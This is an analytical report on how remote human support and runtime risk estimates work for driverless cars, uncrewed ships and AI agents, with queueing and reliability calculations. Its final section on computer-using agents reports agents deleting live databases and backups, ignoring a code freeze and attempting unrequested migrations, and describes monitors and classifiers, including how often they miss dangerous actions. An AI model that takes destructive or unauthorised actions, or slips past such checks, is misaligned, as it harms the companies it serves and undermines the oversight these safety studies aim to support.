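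Another recall followed in November 2026, when Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### The San Francisco power cut

In Austin, an agent gave one wrong answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's agents could not answer the vehicles' requests for help quickly enough.

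Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the power cut of 20 December, explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that the slow answers added to the congestion in some cases. The company suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

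SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described the consequences in its summary of a hearing held on 2 March 2026. People had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews handled at least two of these retrievals. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The backlog also slowed Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews, and city officials reported that one response took almost an hour.

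SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, but this may not be a count of separate vehicles. Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, and 1,500 cars would be about half of the 3,067 in that month's nationwide recall. The figure may instead count stoppages, including repeated ones by the same car. However, SFCTA's wording refers to vehicles, and neither Waymo's account nor the city's resolves the question.

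Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Smith, writing before and after Waymo's explanation, also suggested that the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, or that the cars might have rejected all of the agents' suggestions. Designers can't prevent such errors simply by changing how readily a car accepts advice, because a car that rejects too much advice gets stuck and one that accepts too much may wrongly pass a school bus.

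At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had changed its software, given its telephone staff more training and set up a system for handling the most important problems first. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many agents it has for its fleet or when it would add capacity.

### How a short queue becomes a long one

A centre can seem well staffed on an ordinary day and still fail within minutes. Suppose, for example, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and each requests help once every two hours on average. Each request takes one minute to answer, and 12 agents are on duty.

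The centre gets 500 requests an hour, or 8.33 a minute. Since each takes a minute, 8.33 agents are busy on average. Telephone call centres use the Erlang C formula to calculate how often a caller has to wait, and Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. With N agents and an average of A busy,

P(wait) = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + W)

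where W = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A). For N = 12 and A = 8.33, W is about 766 and the other terms in the denominator add up to about 3,588. The probability of waiting is therefore 766/4,354, or about 18%. The average delay over all requests is

P(wait) × (time per request)/(N − A) = 0.176 × 60 s / 3.67 ≈ 3 s

With 12 agents, 82% of cars get one immediately, and the others wait about 16 seconds on average. These figures alone might lead a manager to think that 12 agents are more than enough.

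Then the power fails, and each moving car asks ten times as often, once every 12 minutes. In the first minute about 83 cars stop to ask, but the agents can release only 12. The Erlang formula no longer applies, because it requires the agents to be able to keep up on average. The backlog can still be calculated. Let H be the number of cars held up, either waiting or getting an answer. Only the 1,000 − H cars that are still moving send new requests, so

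dH/dt = (1,000 − H)/12 − 12

If no cars are held up at the start, the solution is

H = 856 × (1 − e^(−t/12))

with t in minutes. After ten minutes, about 480 cars are held up. The agents release 12 a minute, so the newest car in the queue has to wait about 40 minutes.

The backlog eventually levels off at 856 cars, but only because the 144 still moving send just 12 requests a minute, which is all that the agents can answer. A much smaller surge would also saturate the centre if requests rose by about 45% and stayed there.

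The model leaves out several things that would make a real power cut worse. A stopped car may block others and make them ask for help too. Agents may also take longer to answer when a scene is unfamiliar, and if each answer takes two minutes, the most recent car to ask for help waits almost 90 minutes. But a real car may pull over while it waits, and the model counts it as held up even if it isn't blocking anyone.

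### How many agents would be enough?

Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. This assumes that every vehicle is automated and needs help once every 397 hours, taking five minutes of an operator's time each time. The roughly 12 million vehicles on US roads at any moment would keep only around 2,400 operators busy on average, so most of the 19,072 would be needed to cover shifts and presumably busy periods.

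That would be about one operator for every 600 vehicles on the road, which would make remote support very cheap. But the rate of one request every 397 hours is based on how often the automation disengaged during Waymo's 2018 test driving in California, rather than on requests for help from driverless cars. Confirmation checks could make requests much more frequent. The seven companies would not give Markey the current rate.

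The estimate also assumes that one vehicle's need for help doesn't depend on another's. Goodall points out that about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in the Boston area at once. If they all needed a remote driver at the same time, they would outnumber the operators for the entire country by almost eight to one.

Daw and colleagues studied requests that arrive in batches. In the design they had in mind, a car approaching a difficult spot sends remote agents several simulated versions of what might happen next. Each agent handles one version, so the car has an answer ready for whichever one occurs. One request therefore creates many tasks at once. The mathematics also applies to a power cut that makes many cars ask for help at the same time, and the researchers themselves mention disasters as another use.

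They let the batches of requests and the number of agents grow together and found that the queue then jumps when a batch arrives and gradually shrinks, like the water level in a reservoir. They could then calculate the probability that demand exceeds capacity and choose the number of agents accordingly. They concluded that a remote centre would still be much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

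Batches require much more spare capacity than single requests. If A agents are needed on average and tasks arrive in batches of n, the number needed at any moment has a standard deviation of √(A(n + 1)/2), assuming random arrivals and exponentially distributed task times. A centre might plan for the average plus two standard deviations:

| Agents needed on average | Batch size | Agents to plan for | Spare capacity |
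|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 120 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 165 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,063 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,634 | 63% |

When requests arrive one at a time, a large centre needs proportionally much less spare capacity than a small one. This advantage almost disappears if requests arrive in batches that grow with the fleet, as they would if a company put ten times as many cars into the same city and the power failed there. Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 vehicles, according to a Claims Journal headline, so staffing estimates based on its experience with a smaller fleet may be too low.

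### Which remedies help, and what do they cost?

Waymo could reduce the number of requests, answer the most important ones first, keep more agents available or run fewer cars. Applied to the invented power cut from the start, these remedies give the following results:

| Change | Cars held up after ten minutes | Wait for the newest car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 40 minutes |
| Half as many requests per moving car | 240 | 20 minutes |
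| Twice as many agents | 400 | 17 minutes |
| Half as many cars on the road | 200 | 17 minutes |
| Urgent requests first | 480 | Seconds if urgent, over 40 minutes otherwise |

Doubling the number of agents shortens the wait but still leaves about 400 cars stopped, because cars stop to request help much faster than 24 agents can release them. Halving the number of requests prevents many of the stops.

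Waymo has given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations from remote staff. As a result, nobody checks some of the cars' decisions. Suppose a car misjudges one dark signal in 10,000 without confirmation and one in 100,000 with it. Over 7,000 crossings, dropping the check raises the expected number of misjudgements from 0.07 to 0.7. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a misjudgement would be and how much harm cars would do if they stopped to wait for an answer, for example by delaying an ambulance. Waymo could estimate the benefit of each kind of check by counting in its records how often an agent's answer correctly changed what the car would have done. Removing confirmations helps only with events that designers expect, and an earthquake or a flood could raise different questions from a power cut.

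Priority rules don't increase capacity, but they can protect the most important road users. If 5% of the requests in the example are urgent, about four arrive each minute, and 12 agents can answer them within seconds if the other cars wait longer. But the centre has to know which requests are urgent. A car may not recognise that it is blocking a fire engine, and on 20 December even the emergency crews who could have alerted Waymo had trouble getting through. Smith adds that robotaxis were blocking one another, so agents may have to release them in a particular order, which a system that treats each car separately can't plan.

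Reserve agents are the remedy closest to what resilience engineers recommend, because they can deal with questions that no designer foresaw. Keeping up with the tenfold surge in the example would take at least 77 agents, but only eight or nine of them would be busy on an ordinary day. Companies could share reserves between cities, or train supervisors and other staff to help. Either approach works only if the reserves can start quickly. If 72 extra agents join the original 12 after ten minutes, clearing the queue takes another 20 minutes. Reserves also need practice, because people who rarely do this work may answer slowly or make the kind of mistake that sent the car past the school bus.

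Reducing the fleet is the most dependable way to cut demand for remote help, since a safely parked car needs none. In the example, 12 agents can support only about 150 cars during the surge, so the operator would have to withdraw roughly 85% of its fleet. It would have to begin in the first few minutes, before the backlog is obvious, because cars already waiting for help can't easily leave the road. Early withdrawal also takes transport away from people who may need it. Fortune describes a San Francisco resident who called an Uber to the airport because the power cut had closed his train station, and whose driver had to swerve between five Waymo cars to reach him. An operator that withdraws its cars for every brief power disturbance will also lose customers.

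All four remedies work better if the cars wait somewhere harmless, such as the kerb or a side street. A forty-minute wait there is a nuisance for the passenger, but blocking a fire station for that long may lead to deaths. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars usually pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. The office points out that this assumes a car can find and reach a safe place without advice. If a disaster also disabled the mobile phone network, extra agents and priority rules would not help, and the cars would have to clear the road by themselves.

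## Can human performance be part of the running risk estimate?

A remote agent with ten cars waiting is less likely to help the next one in time than an agent with none. A running risk estimate could reflect this if engineers knew how likely the agent was to fail under the current conditions. The field of human reliability analysis estimates such probabilities. Engineers developed it mainly for nuclear power plants, where operators have to respond correctly to rare emergencies.

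### From a task to an error probability

The analyst first defines a task, such as noticing an alarm and choosing a safe course within four minutes, then estimates the human error probability under ordinary conditions and adjusts it for the actual ones. SPAR-H, a simplified method prepared for the US nuclear regulator in 2005, starts with one failure in 100 for working out what is wrong and one in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies the relevant base rate by a factor for each condition that makes the task harder or easier, such as the time available, stress, training and the quality of the displays.

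Suppose an operator has to work out why a ship has raised an alarm, with a base rate of 1%. With invented multipliers, time pressure raises this fivefold, a high workload doubles it and a confusing display quadruples it, which gives 40%. If the operator is also new to the job and this triples the figure, the result is an impossible 120%. When at least three conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses

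P(error) = pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

where p is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers. With p = 1% and M = 120, the result is 55%. The formula keeps the probability below 100%, but it is a mathematical correction, not a measurement of how these conditions combine.

The base rates come from plant records, simulator exercises and expert judgement. Serious errors are rare, so analysts often have to rely on judgement. Many estimates in THERP, a method from 1983, are uncertain by a factor of three to ten in each direction. With a factor of ten, an estimate of 1% has a range of 0.1% to 10%.

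Numbers from control rooms may also not suit people who supervise vehicles from a distance. *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from the tasks of crews on conventional ships and relied partly on experts to suggest what could go wrong when the crew is ashore. This approach can easily miss tasks that exist only ashore, such as working out which of several ships has raised an alarm. At a 2024 workshop described in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025), several experts argued that existing models of human error need adapting for autonomous operations. *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), which summarises an earlier workshop in the same series, gives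 a reason similar to Bainbridge's, that the tasks automation leaves to people may be few but can be demanding and critical for safety.

### A person as a barrier

When a person has to act before a deadline, analysts can calculate the probability of success from response times. The person succeeds as a barrier if the response takes less time than is available. Response times usually have a long tail of slow cases, so a common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Then

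P(success) = Φ((ln T − ln m)/σ)

where T is the time available, m is the median response time, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

In an invented example, σ is 0.5 and an agent has 20 seconds to answer. With a median response time of 10 seconds, the probability of success is Φ(1.39), or about 92%. If a high workload raises the median to 15 seconds, the probability of success falls to Φ(0.58), or about 72%. A 50% increase in the median time therefore more than triples the probability of failure, from about 8% to 28%. In a bow-tie calculation, the agent's failure probability takes the same place as that of a technical barrier.

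| Situation | Time left to respond | Median response | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal workload | 20 s | 10 s | 92% |
| Normal workload, 0.25 s connection delay | 19.75 s | 10 s | 91% |
| Normal workload, 5 s wait for an agent | 15 s | 10 s | 79% |
| High workload | 20 s | 15 s | 72% |
| High workload, 5 s wait for an agent | 15 s | 15 s | 50% |
| High workload, warning 10 s earlier | 30 s | 15 s | 92% |

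The last row suggests that a vehicle could use the estimate to give a busy agent more time by slowing down or asking for help sooner.

The calculation needs the spread of response times as well as the median. If σ is 0.8 instead of 0.5, a median of 10 seconds gives only 81% success, because more responses are very slow. A prompt answer can also be wrong, as when a remote agent told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. If 5% of the timely answers are wrong, the 92% success rate falls to 87%.

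A shared cause can make both the human agent and the automation more likely to fail. If a storm makes the automation fail five times as often and raises the agent's workload as in the example, the combined failure rate rises about 17-fold.

### Following the ship and its operator together

Marilia Ramos, Christoph Thieme, Ingrid Utne and Ali Mosleh developed a method called human-system interaction in autonomy (H-SIA) to show how a machine's failure leads to a person's. An error probability for a single task does not show this. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) introduced the method for ship collisions. Analysts first draw a diagram of the events that can follow an initial problem. They then list the tasks of the ship and the people side by side and mark where one depends on another. *A generic approach to analysing failures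 in human* (2020) added fault trees, which trace each failed event back to basic failures of hardware, software or people.

The task lists divide all work into collecting information, making a decision and acting. Researchers first used this division to model nuclear plant operators, and H-SIA applies it to machines too. In *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control*, Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) used the task analysis to write an emergency procedure for a planned 25-passenger ferry in the Norwegian town of Florø. The ferry has no crew on board and is not meant to carry life rafts. If it detects a fire or a leak, it sends an alarm and holds its position or drops an anchor. A safety supervisor then sets out in a boat, while a colleague in the control centre talks to the passengers and calls the emergency services.

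The analysis produced a list of what each person needs to know at each step, such as the location and severity of a fire. The list contains no probabilities. Thieme and colleagues say further work must show whether the arrangement is as safe as a conventional crew. They also note that employing two people ashore for one ferry is not commercially attractive, so the same staff may later support several. The designers would then need to know how often two ferries have an emergency at once.

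*Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Considering Mental Workload* (Liu and Che, 2026) describes a collision scenario that suits a worked example. An uncrewed ship must give way to another ship approaching from its right. Its software raises an alarm ashore and proposes a manoeuvre. An operator, who normally watches six ships, accepts the proposal or takes manual control. Suppose the uncrewed ship has just lost its radar and a collision is eight minutes away. The ship needs four minutes to turn clear, so the operator has four minutes to respond.

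| Step | Ship | Shore operator | How a failure can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Detects the radar fault and sends an alarm | Notices which of six ships needs help | Without an alarm, the operator does not start |
| Collect information | Sends camera images and the positions other ships broadcast | Studies both ships | A boat that is missing from the ship's data is also missing from the operator's screen |
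| Decide | Proposes a turn | Accepts or rejects it | The operator approves a turn towards the missing boat |
| Act | Turns, or follows remote commands | Checks the turn or steers | A lost connection stops the commands |

Suppose the alarm arrives in 99% of cases, the operator chooses a safe course in 95% and the ship carries it out in 99%. A median response of two minutes again gives a 92% chance of responding in time, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two times. Multiplying the four figures gives an 85% chance that every step succeeds. If a high workload raises the median to three minutes, that chance falls to 67%.

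The multiplication does not account for the most serious problem in the table, which is that a radar failure makes the software more likely to propose a bad turn and the operator less likely to recognise it, because both use the same incomplete data. The operator could call the coastal traffic service, which has its own radar, but if the call takes one of the four minutes, the chance of finishing in time falls from 92% to 79%. Even if the operator then chose correctly 99% of the time, the call would be worthwhile only if they would otherwise choose correctly less than about 85% of the time.

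### Risk models with an operator in them

Bayesian networks can represent how human performance affects risk. *Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes one that Thieme and Utne built in 2017 for human-supervised underwater vehicles. The network links operator and vehicle performance to technical, human and organisational factors, and shows how these affect mission risk. For ships, Liu and Che cite a study by Guo and others in which the probability of failure was most sensitive to whether the remote supervisor's intervention failed.

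Dynamic human reliability models go further and let the error probability change during an event. One basis for this is CREAM, a method published in 1998 by Hollnagel, who later helped found resilience engineering. It distinguishes four modes of control, from "strategic", in which people plan well ahead, to "scrambled", in which their actions are almost random. People move between modes depending on the time left and the number of goals they have. In CREAM, the error probability is below 1% in the strategic mode and between 10% and 100% in the scrambled mode.

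Liu and Che model overload in more detail. They score how much each task demands of the operator's eyes, ears, thinking and movement, and treat the operator as overloaded if the total exceeds 25. An overloaded operator may misread or skip information, then reject a correct manoeuvre and take manual control, which adds work and makes further errors more likely.

Overload is a shared cause, like the worn brakes and the slush in earlier examples, so multiplying the separate error probabilities would understate how often the errors occur together. The sharp threshold is not very realistic, since a score of 24 counts as manageable and 26 as overload. The score also describes only the tasks, so a tired operator gets the same score as a rested one.

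Models that run fast enough to guide a ship may leave out the operator. In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) used a Bayesian network to plan a simulated ship's route into the harbour of Kristiansund, Norway. At many points along each possible route, the network estimates the likelihood and severity of a collision or grounding from data such as water depth and the distance to other ships. The software combines these estimates into a score from 0 to 1 and rejects any stretch of the route that scores above 0.15. Each calculation takes about 0.19 milliseconds, so the software can run about 88,000 in the 16.7 seconds before the next plan is due.

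Gezer and colleagues set the strengths of the network's links themselves and did not calibrate them to accident data, so the scores can rank routes but are not accident rates. They describe no variable for a shore operator. Engineers could add one, because the planner accepts any network that meets a few requirements. One of these is that the software can calculate the network's inputs for every point it considers. If the ship would reach a point in ten minutes, the software would need to forecast the operator's workload at that time, and that workload depends on what happens to the other ships.

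### Measuring the operator's state

Queue length and connection delay are the easiest live inputs to use, because a control centre's computers can record them and both directly shorten the time available. In the earlier example, a five-second wait led to a loss of 13 percentage points, while a quarter-second delay led to a loss of less than one. A centre that wants to improve its estimate with little effort should therefore start with queue length.

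Measuring a person's mental state is harder. In Liang and colleagues' takeover study, eye tracking and the drivers' own ratings reduced the typical error in predicted takeover times only from 1.31 to 1.12 seconds. Suppose a driver is predicted to take over in five seconds and has seven seconds available. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, the calculated chance of taking over in time is 94% with the larger error and 96% with the smaller one. The extra measurements barely change the estimate for a typical driver, but they matter more when they show that a driver is unusually slow.

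A live system's predictions would probably be less accurate than the study's. Liang and colleagues also built a model from the ten most informative measures of takeover time. Three questionnaire scores, available only after each takeover, contributed 53% of its predictive power, and seven gaze measures contributed the other 47%. The recordings ran from 30 seconds before the alarm until the driver had changed lanes, so they include behaviour that a system could not have observed when it sounded the alarm. Gaze was more useful for predicting how soon drivers would look back at the road, where the number of glances at the road contributed 46% by itself.

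These results come from drivers in a simulator, and remote staff have different tasks and displays. A company would need to compare the predictions with its own staff's response times, including cases where nobody responded.

Staff also have good reasons to object to eye tracking. It can reveal tiredness, illness or boredom, and an employer could use the recordings to decide on pay or dismissal. Consent means little if people can lose their jobs for refusing. People who fear punishment for looking tired may try to hide it, which would make the risk estimate less accurate. Surveillance can also do little for safety, as in Tempe, where Uber recorded its operator but rarely watched the recordings.

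A less intrusive system could process eye movements at the workstation, delete the images immediately and use the result only to send requests to someone else. An agreement with staff could rule out using the data for discipline. Queue length avoids most of these problems because it describes the whole centre, but an employer could easily use individual response times to rank staff by performance. Since gaze improves predictions only modestly, an employer needs stronger evidence of a safety benefit before recording it throughout a shift.

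### What an error probability leaves out

Resilience engineers raise a more basic objection that an error probability covers failures at tasks an analyst has listed, while much of what people contribute is unplanned recovery. Better measurements would not remove this objection. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* describes a wider debate over whether methods based on human error are still useful in practice. *Resilience Engineering on the Road* reports calls to drop the term "human error" and to study how a whole system varies in normal operation.

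The definition of error can make the problem worse. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, analysts count a human error when an operator's action does not match the expected system state, the procedures or other crew members' actions. By that definition, an operator who departs from the procedure to prevent a collision may be counted as making an error.

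Leaving out recoveries can reverse a design decision. In this hypothetical comparison, a service has 1,000 foreseen and 20 unforeseen events a year.

| | With an operator | With automation only |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 foreseen events | 10 | 5 |
| Failures in 20 unforeseen events | 8 | 20 |
| All failures | 18 | 25 |

Removing the operator raises the number of failures by more than a third, but an analyst who considers only the foreseen events will conclude that it halves the number.

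Accident statistics also do not show how many accidents crews prevented. Gezer and colleagues, for example, cite the European Maritime Safety Agency's finding that 54.2% of the marine casualties and incidents investigated from 2015 to 2024 involved at least one human action as an accident event. They note that removing the crew may avoid some accidents but make others more severe, because nobody is on board to contain the damage. In *Assessment of resilience in a maritime autonomous transport system*, Mørkrid, Fjørtoft and colleagues therefore want planners to consider how people and technology will work together in each part of a voyage, from the open sea to the quay.

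Reliability analysts have modelled recovery for decades. In THERP, a second person may notice and correct the first person's mistake. If an operator errs on 5% of tasks and a colleague misses 20% of those errors, 1% of tasks end with an uncorrected error. THERP also allows for dependence, where two people are likely to make the same mistake. When dependence is high, it replaces the colleague's probability of missing the error, p, with (1 + p)/2. The 20% then becomes 60%, and 3% of tasks end with an uncorrected error. A colleague who looks at the same incomplete screen is therefore much less useful than one with a separate source of information.

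Paglioni and colleagues call people the part of a system best equipped to help it recover from unexpected disturbances, and reject the idea that reliability analysts must see them mainly as a source of failure. They argue that designs which make operators more reliable can also make the system more resilient. Their measure of recovery allows for a system that ends up better or worse than before the failure. But analysts still have to estimate how well and how quickly people will recover, and Paglioni and colleagues offer no way to do so for an event that nobody has imagined.

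The reply is convincing for foreseen recoveries, such as a second check or a call to the traffic service, and a risk model that omits these is incomplete. It does not work for improvised recoveries. If a company recorded that its staff recovered from 12 of 20 surprises, this would suggest a recovery rate of 60%. But next year's surprises will be different, so this rate is much weaker evidence than the same rate for a task that staff repeat every day. A control centre that uses a running estimate should therefore keep some staff free even when the estimated risk is low.

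## Do these methods carry over to AI agents that work on computers?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its risk can change during a task, as a vehicle's does during a trip. An agent tidying temporary files can do little damage, but a few minutes later it may find a password that lets it delete a company's customer records.

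### Hazards, barriers and safe states

The terms for vehicles have fairly close counterparts:

| Term | Driverless car | Agent that edits code or manages accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Approaching an obstacle too fast | Having access to live customer data during a routine clean-up |
| Barrier | Emergency braking | A check before each command, or a backup |
| Operational design domain | Roads, speeds and weather | The files, accounts and services it may use |
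| Minimal risk condition | Parked at the kerb | Changes either finished or undone, and the agent paused |

*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a program that checks an agent's actions before they run. The program has a language model rate each action for data exposure, damage to systems, misuse of credentials, going beyond the task and how hard the action is to undo. Unlike a collision, deleting a file can be undone if the company has a copy. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of almost a million actions by agents running on the company's Claude models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But if each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

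Backups protect a company only if the agent can't delete them too. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes rental-management software, along with the backups. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a single request to the hosting provider removed both. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. An engineer who multiplied the chance of a mistaken deletion by the chance of losing the backups separately would have greatly underestimated this risk, because both losses had a single cause, as when slush blocked both of a car's sensors.

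Instructions are also weak barriers. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. The freeze evidently did not revoke the agent's permission to delete it.

### When stopping does harm

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts from an old database table to a new one, and deletes each old record after copying it. A monitor stops the agent after 4,000 accounts. The billing software still reads the old table, so it can't find those 4,000 customers. If engineers switch it to the new table, it can't find the other 6,000. Stopping halfway is worse than finishing or never starting, unless the copying was faulty.

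Engineers can avoid this with a transaction, a group of database changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops partway, the database discards the unfinished changes. But a transaction can't recall emails or payments that the agent has already sent. The minimal risk condition therefore depends on the task, and engineers have to plan it before the agent starts, for instance by keeping the old table until someone has checked the new one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an internal log of incidents in which agents attempted such migrations on a live database without being asked to.

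### Scoring an agent's actions

The closest counterpart to a car's running risk estimate is ProbGuard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no other study in its collection that treated an agent's safety as a probability. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe an agent's situation by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They count how often recorded runs moved from each situation to each other one. The risk in situation s is then

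risk(s) = Σ over next situations s′ of [P(s′ | s) × risk(s′)]

where the risk is 1 in an unsafe situation and 0 once the task has ended safely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has access to a live database. At each step it has a 20% chance of finishing, a 1% chance of running a destructive command and a 79% chance of carrying on as before. Its risk r satisfies r = 0.01 + 0.79r, so r is about 4.8%. A check that considered only the next step would put it at 1%.

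Wang, Wei and colleagues tested driving and household tasks, where experts can list the relevant facts. In the household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider when its risk was too high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Listing the relevant facts is much harder for a coding agent, which can write a new program with effects that nobody listed.

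*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a list. It is designed to catch sequences in which each step looks routine, such as finding an internal file, moving it to a workspace folder and later creating a public link. The network scores immediate and accumulated danger separately, and the program combines the scores so that one high score is enough to trigger a response. With equal weights, an immediate score of 0.1 and accumulated scores of 0.4 and 0.5 would give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.73.

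DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96% of long unsafe sequences, and each check took 25 milliseconds. In a separate trial with live agents, its safety rate was 73% and it preserved 90% of the agents' usefulness. Lin and colleagues set its thresholds using safe sequences, which controls how often it interrupts harmless work but doesn't show that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm.

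*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a risk budget that all its steps share. Suppose the budget is 20 points and earlier steps have used 12, leaving eight. The next action would add one point in 95% of sampled outcomes and ten in the rest. The average of 1.45 points fits the remaining budget, but the program rejects the action because it uses the worst outcomes, which exceed the budget. The agent then tries something else, and after several failures the program ends the task with a fixed reply. This reply is meant to be safe, but it may not be if earlier steps have left a database half changed.

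On one benchmark, this method cut the success rate of attacks on agents running GPT-4o from 48% to 4%. On another, with the newer GPT-5.2, it cut the success rate of attacks that inserted malicious instructions into the user's request only from 70% to 48%, so a company could not rely on it as the only barrier.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that risk scores should not replace fixed prohibitions. A company might forbid agents to send personal data outside the company without explicit approval, whatever the score. It could then use scores to decide which permitted actions need extra approval or logging. Schneider and colleagues similarly keep a simple protection alongside a car's risk estimate.

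### A check in everyday use

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second language model checks risky actions in place of the user. This classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them.

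| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

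Most alarms are probably still false. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier blocks about 40 harmless actions for each dangerous one. A blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the job, so a false alarm is much less disruptive than an unnecessary stop on a motorway. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If no person is available, the program ends the session, which again is appropriate only if stopping is safe.

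### How people supervise agents

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

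Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not necessarily a reduction in oversight. Users who approve every command rarely need to interrupt, but once they let the agent work, they can watch its overall direction and step in when something looks wrong. The technology news site The Decoder, however, stresses that interruptions increased only slightly.

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not show how many harmful actions people prevented, and watching cannot help when the damage takes nine seconds.

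The evidence is stronger that asking people to approve every action is a poor form of oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, much like the decline in vigilance among people who supervise other automation.

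The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Engineers who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore have overestimated even this small benefit.

Anthropic tested its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The results show that routine click-through review is a weak barrier. They do not show that careful review is useless, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

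### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide work among themselves, and a team of agents may be less safe than one agent running the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

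Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who worked on separate parts and could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

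The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to four points, a drop of 84%. The link was weaker in the news task. The language model that judged the behaviours from transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgement.

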